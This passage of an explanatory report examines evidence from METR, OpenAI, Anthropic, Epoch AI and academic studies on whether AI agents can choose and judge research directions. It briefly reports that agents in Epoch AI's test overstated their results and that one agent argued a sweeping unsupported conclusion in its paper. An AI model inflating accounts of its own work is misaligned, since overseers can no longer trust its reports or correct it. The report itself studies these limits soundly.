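The experts had the same feedback as Opus 5.5, so feedback cannot explain why the model beat them. The model must also have proposed better experiments, learned more from the results, or both. The two studies also used different baselines. Kanke compared models with chance and simple rules, so human researchers might have ranked their experiments no better than the models did.

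The task in rTaste may also have been harder than it looks. All five experiments came from the same model, which had presumably already dropped its weakest ideas, so they may have differed little in value. The auditors' favourite was partly a matter of opinion, so even a perfect judge would sometimes disagree with it. The models also had the information that every experiment would run whatever they chose, which gave them less reason to rank carefully.

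Kanke suggests a study that would combine the two designs. A model would receive a fixed budget to divide among its own experiments and could change its plans after seeing the first results. Human researchers would get the same budget. Unlike in TasteVal, the planner would have to decide which questions to spend the budget on. Its choices would also determine which experiments are run, which is not the case in rTaste.

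## Evidence from working laboratories and workplaces

In most of these trials, someone had written down the task before the AI began, but real projects are rarely described so well. An engineer may know things that no document records, such as that a certain server fails under heavy load, or that a colleague tried the obvious idea two years ago and dropped it.

An AI may do badly on a real project because it lacks local context, judges the facts badly, or carries out a good plan badly. If it lacks context, it may propose an idea that was already tried, because nobody recorded the failure. A note about the earlier attempt would solve that problem, but not poor judgment or poor execution. Few studies of real work test such remedies one at a time, so outsiders usually have to infer the cause from the details of what went wrong. Companies that sell AI also hold many of the best records of its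 use at work, so it matters who measured the results.

### Programmers who knew their own code

METR, a non-profit organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a randomised trial in the first half of 2025 that is directly relevant to unwritten knowledge. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 tasks, such as bugs to fix, in large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of about five years. For each task, METR decided at random whether the programmer could use AI. The programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, although they had expected it to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%.

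METR's researchers thought the slowdown had several causes, one of which was that the programmers knew things about their projects that the AI did not. A maintainer may know, for example, that an odd-looking piece of code is there because another program depends on it. Collins would call this mostly relational tacit knowledge, which people could write down but don't. The slowdown was larger on tasks the programmers already knew well, which would fit with their unwritten knowledge having mattered. However, someone who already knows exactly what to write gains little from any assistant, even a well-informed one. The AI's poor execution also contributed, since the programmers accepted fewer than half of its suggestions and spent time checking and correcting its code. To isolate the effect of missing context, METR would have had to give the AI the programmers' own notes on some tasks and not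 on others.

METR has less to gain from such results than an AI company does. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that it takes no payment for its evaluations and risk assessments, although companies including OpenAI and Anthropic have given it access to models and free use of them.

The trial used models from early 2025, and METR has struggled to repeat it with newer ones. In a follow-up that began later that year, many programmers held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. Those who returned from the original trial took about 18% less time with AI, but the margin of error included no effect. AI would probably have helped most on the tasks they held back, so the true reduction may be larger. If so, unwritten knowledge was less of a barrier than it had seemed, or newer models can recover more of it from the code.

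By July 2026, METR (2026) said that accurate experiments of this kind were very difficult to run. It cited programmers' estimates that AI roughly doubled their productivity, but advised interpreting them with great caution. The programmers in the original trial had misjudged even the direction of the effect.

### Delegated tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI has published two reports on how its own researchers use coding agents, which are models that write and run programs by themselves. *Research acceleration* (2026) appeared in September, and a second report with the same main title followed in November. OpenAI sells these agents and aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, so it benefits from favorable results, though it also published some unfavorable ones. In the September analysis, an automatic classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks with unclear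 outcomes.

According to OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026), the estimated success rate of its agents working without help rose between March and October 2026 from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI acknowledges that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegated, which could explain some of the improvement, as the news site Infobae notes in *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026).

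Success also varied greatly between kinds of work. The table's figures for technical questions and for building environments come from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news account of the November report.

| Kind of task | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
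| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

These figures do not adjust for difficulty, so monitoring may be an easier task. It also has clear signals, such as a run that stops or an error that suddenly rises. Code for running finished models has to fit into a large existing system. An agent could fail at writing it because it doesn't know why colleagues built the system as they did, or because it makes a small mistake in a long program. Poor judgement about goals is a less likely cause of failure, since a researcher had already chosen the task.

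Agents seem to handle some problems that require local knowledge well. OpenAI's staff report that agents are very good at solving problems with the company's own research software. Several teams used to hold regular sessions to help researchers with such problems, but attendance fell in 2026 and one team stopped holding them. Researchers also posted fewer requests in one of the main channels for technical help. They would presumably have gone back to their colleagues if the agents' answers had often been wrong. Agents can therefore use code, error messages and other records to work out much of what new employees used to learn by asking, even if nobody wrote a guide.

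In the six months before the September report, over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. A researcher who intervenes may be supplying a missing fact, changing the plan or correcting a mistake. OpenAI did not publish a count of each kind of intervention, which would have shown directly how much each of the three explanations matters.

A success rate of 46% also limits what an agent can do alone on a longer project. If a project has five such tasks in a row and any failure ends it, the agent will finish about 2% of the time (0.46⁵). An agent that notices its failures and tries again will do better, but noticing them takes judgement. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work agents appear to have completed can contain mistakes that people have to correct.

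These results look weak beside those from standard tests. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a model from early 2026 could complete about half of the METR test tasks that take a person 12 hours. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that such tests favour tidy tasks, because a program has to mark the answers, and that real work is much messier. This probably explains part of the gap. The two measures also count human time differently. The people timed on test tasks are often new to the code, so a task that takes them 12 hours might take only three for an insider with local knowledge, and a company's records would show the shorter time.

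### Choosing the next step at Anthropic

Anthropic has tried to measure judgement separately from execution. It took records of its researchers working with Claude between January and March 2026 on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher took an unhelpful direction and later corrected course. Various Claude models were shown only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the model's proposal was better than the step the researcher took.

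Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons. Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

Anthropic chose moments at which the researcher's step could have been improved, so, as it points out, the 64% does not mean that Mythos Preview has better judgement than the researchers. An equally able colleague would also have beaten many of those steps. Anthropic also ran the test on 127 moments at which the researcher's next step was already strong, and the models' proposals won only about 20% of the time. If Mythos Preview wins 64% of comparisons when the researcher's step is weak and 20% when it is strong, more than two-thirds of the steps in ordinary research would have to be weak for it to win more than half overall.

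The judge also had unequal information about the two options. It had evidence that the researcher's step had led to a detour, but nobody had tried the model's proposal, which might have led to a worse one. Anthropic makes and sells both the model under test and the judge, and a judge may be biased toward proposals that resemble its own. Anthropic also uses its findings to argue that the world needs the option of slowing AI development, so striking results support both its commercial and political aims.

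The rise from 51% to 64%, about 17 more wins out of 129, is better evidence because every model faced the same moments. Some of the rise could come from newer models writing proposals that sound more convincing to the judge, but the simplest explanation is that they got better at choosing. The models had only the written record of the session, while the researcher also had anything they knew and hadn't typed. Some of the models' losses at the strong moments may therefore be due to missing facts rather than poor judgement.

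Anthropic's models do far better when the goal and the scoring method are fixed. The company gives each new model a program that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the program as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. As in TasteVal, a model that can measure the result of every attempt does not need to predict which one will work.

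Anthropic also let a group of agents choose their own experiments on how to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one, an open problem in AI safety. Training on the weak model's answers normally gives worse results than training on correct ones. Two human researchers closed about 23% of this gap in roughly a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours, for about $18,000. People had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not carry over cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. The agents had searched for whatever scored best on the models they could test, so part of their method's success may have come from peculiarities of those models, as the optimizer's curse would predict.

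### Research questions without a score

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI agent on research tasks that had no score. The tasks were the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personalities that language models adopt. The other was about detecting when the data given to a certain type of model no longer resemble the data it learned from. The agent, which ran Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 for its own reasoning and a separate budget for experiments. It had to answer each question in a paper good enough for the conference, and one of the researchers who wrote the original paper then reviewed the result.

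Both reviewers rejected the agents' papers, giving them 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. Yet the agents had reviewed the literature and done all the engineering, including repairing faulty computing set-ups and running hundreds of experiments. They had human help only with a bug in the software that connected the model to its tools. Their first ideas were also good, and both reviewers found them similar to their own early approaches to the same questions.

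The agents went wrong when they had to decide which ideas to keep. They tried the most ambitious idea first on small artificial or hand-picked datasets, dropped it when the result was weak, and then did the same with the next. In the project on detecting changed data, the agent discarded six approaches within 14 hours and never returned to any of them, although it had about 110 hours left. It then argued in its paper that no method of this type could work, which its reviewer called "a huge leap". In the other project, the agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

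Weak trials make pruning unreliable. If a small experiment can detect a real effect only 30% of the time, pruning by its results will discard a sound idea 70% of the time. With two sound ideas, it will discard both about half the time (0.7² = 0.49). Short pilots helped Foster and colleagues' agent, but they tested programs with a clear score, which these research questions did not have. An experienced researcher who gets a poor result from a small test will often suspect the test before giving up the idea.

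Ignorance of the field's standards does not explain the failure well. The agents could send their drafts to several AI reviewers, including a copy of the model that saw only the finished paper. In about fifteen rounds, that copy never recommended acceptance, and its comments included many of the faults the human reviewers later found, such as hand-picked test cases. The agents therefore had access to this knowledge, but the comments listed serious faults alongside trivial ones, and the agents gave them similar weight. They added qualifications to their claims instead of designing better experiments.

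Kirgis and colleagues warn that they cannot tell whether the model was good at judging papers but poor at generating them, because both papers were bad and a judge that rejects everything would have given the same verdicts. The AI reviews were also too lenient, mostly recommending a "weak reject" where the experts saw no case for publication.

Some failures were in execution. Both papers exceeded the conference's page limit, and the agents forgot rules about how long to explore and how often to seek reviews. They also left more than half of their reasoning budget unused. The software bug may have contributed, because each crash erased some of the agent's working memory. One project had 14 crashes and the other had five, but the two papers had much the same faults.

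Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's own software. The agent again relied on experiments that were too small and contributed nothing new, though it found real data of the right kind. This time it made the opposite budgeting mistake, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days.

The study covers only two questions. The reviewers had already answered both in their own way and knew that an AI had written the papers. Members of the core team also disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. Before the runs, the team asked twelve collaborators for predictions. The median estimate was a 30% chance that an agent would produce a paper worth at least a weak acceptance, so failure was no great surprise. But nine of the eleven who answered a question about engineering wrongly expected the agents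 to get stuck in errors they could not resolve.

### Finding a method that people had already found

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe a test in which Epoch AI, a research group that does not build leading models, asked AI agents to invent a better way of training language models. Epoch compared the results with those of a recent human method that the agents had never seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents ran experiments costing thousands of dollars, but their best attempt achieved only 15% of the human method's improvement. The agents also overstated their results in their reports.

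The agents were compared with a method that researchers published because it worked, which is a demanding standard. Many other teams were presumably working on similar problems with less success, and a typical team with the same budget might not have matched the method either. The agents fell well short of a recent human success, but the test does not show that they did worse than an average researcher. Missing local context is unlikely to explain the shortfall, since the problem did not depend on one company's private systems. The inflated reports suggest that the agents judged their results poorly, which would also make an agent stop searching too early.

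Agents may also stay close to known methods because they have read too much about them. Prime Intellect, an AI company, had seen agents struggle to find new ideas in a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It suspected that they were paying too much attention to other people's entries, so it cut off their internet access for a later round. The agents still found no fundamentally new method, and their best results combined techniques similar to published ones. But the models differed widely in which experiments they chose, how carefully they ran them and how they interpreted noisy results. Since all the models faced the same contest, these differences must come from judgement and execution.

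Epoch AI reported related weaknesses in November 2026, after trying models on its staff's work. The models tended to recycle existing ideas and stop at their first attempt, and they rated their own output above better work by people. A planner that overrates its own work in this way will reject good suggestions from colleagues, even when it has all the local context it needs.

### Who chooses the questions

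According to the September report, people at OpenAI still set research priorities and decide which ideas and results to pursue. High-level planning made up a very small part of what the agents wrote. Researchers may prefer to keep the planning even if an agent could do it well, so this small share shows only what they delegate.

OpenAI also asked its researchers where the main ideas behind two recent models had come from. Pre-training researchers credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, Infobae reports. For GPT-6.2 Astra, they said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One researcher said that Codex had found key insights, and another said that their own idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named. These answers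 are weak evidence of the ideas' origins, because people may overrate their own part in joint work. Some researchers also said that agents lacked research taste, though one had no confidence that people would keep their lead in ideas for long.

Anthropic likewise considers people better, for now, at choosing problems, deciding which results to trust and recognising dead ends. But it argues that AI research could speed up a great deal even if models never learn these skills, because major new ideas arrive years apart and most progress comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. The argument is plausible for work where attempts are cheap and results are clear, which is where the models do best. It is less convincing for the largest training runs, which are too expensive to repeat many times.

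When ideas become easier to carry out, people also have more of them to choose from. Anthropic reports that its staff now produce far more ideas, tools and projects than the company can pursue. If a laboratory can run ten large experiments a year and its list of candidates grows from 100 to 1,000, it has to reject 99% of them instead of 90%. Unless its judgement improves, more of the ten it chooses will be ideas that looked promising but don't work.
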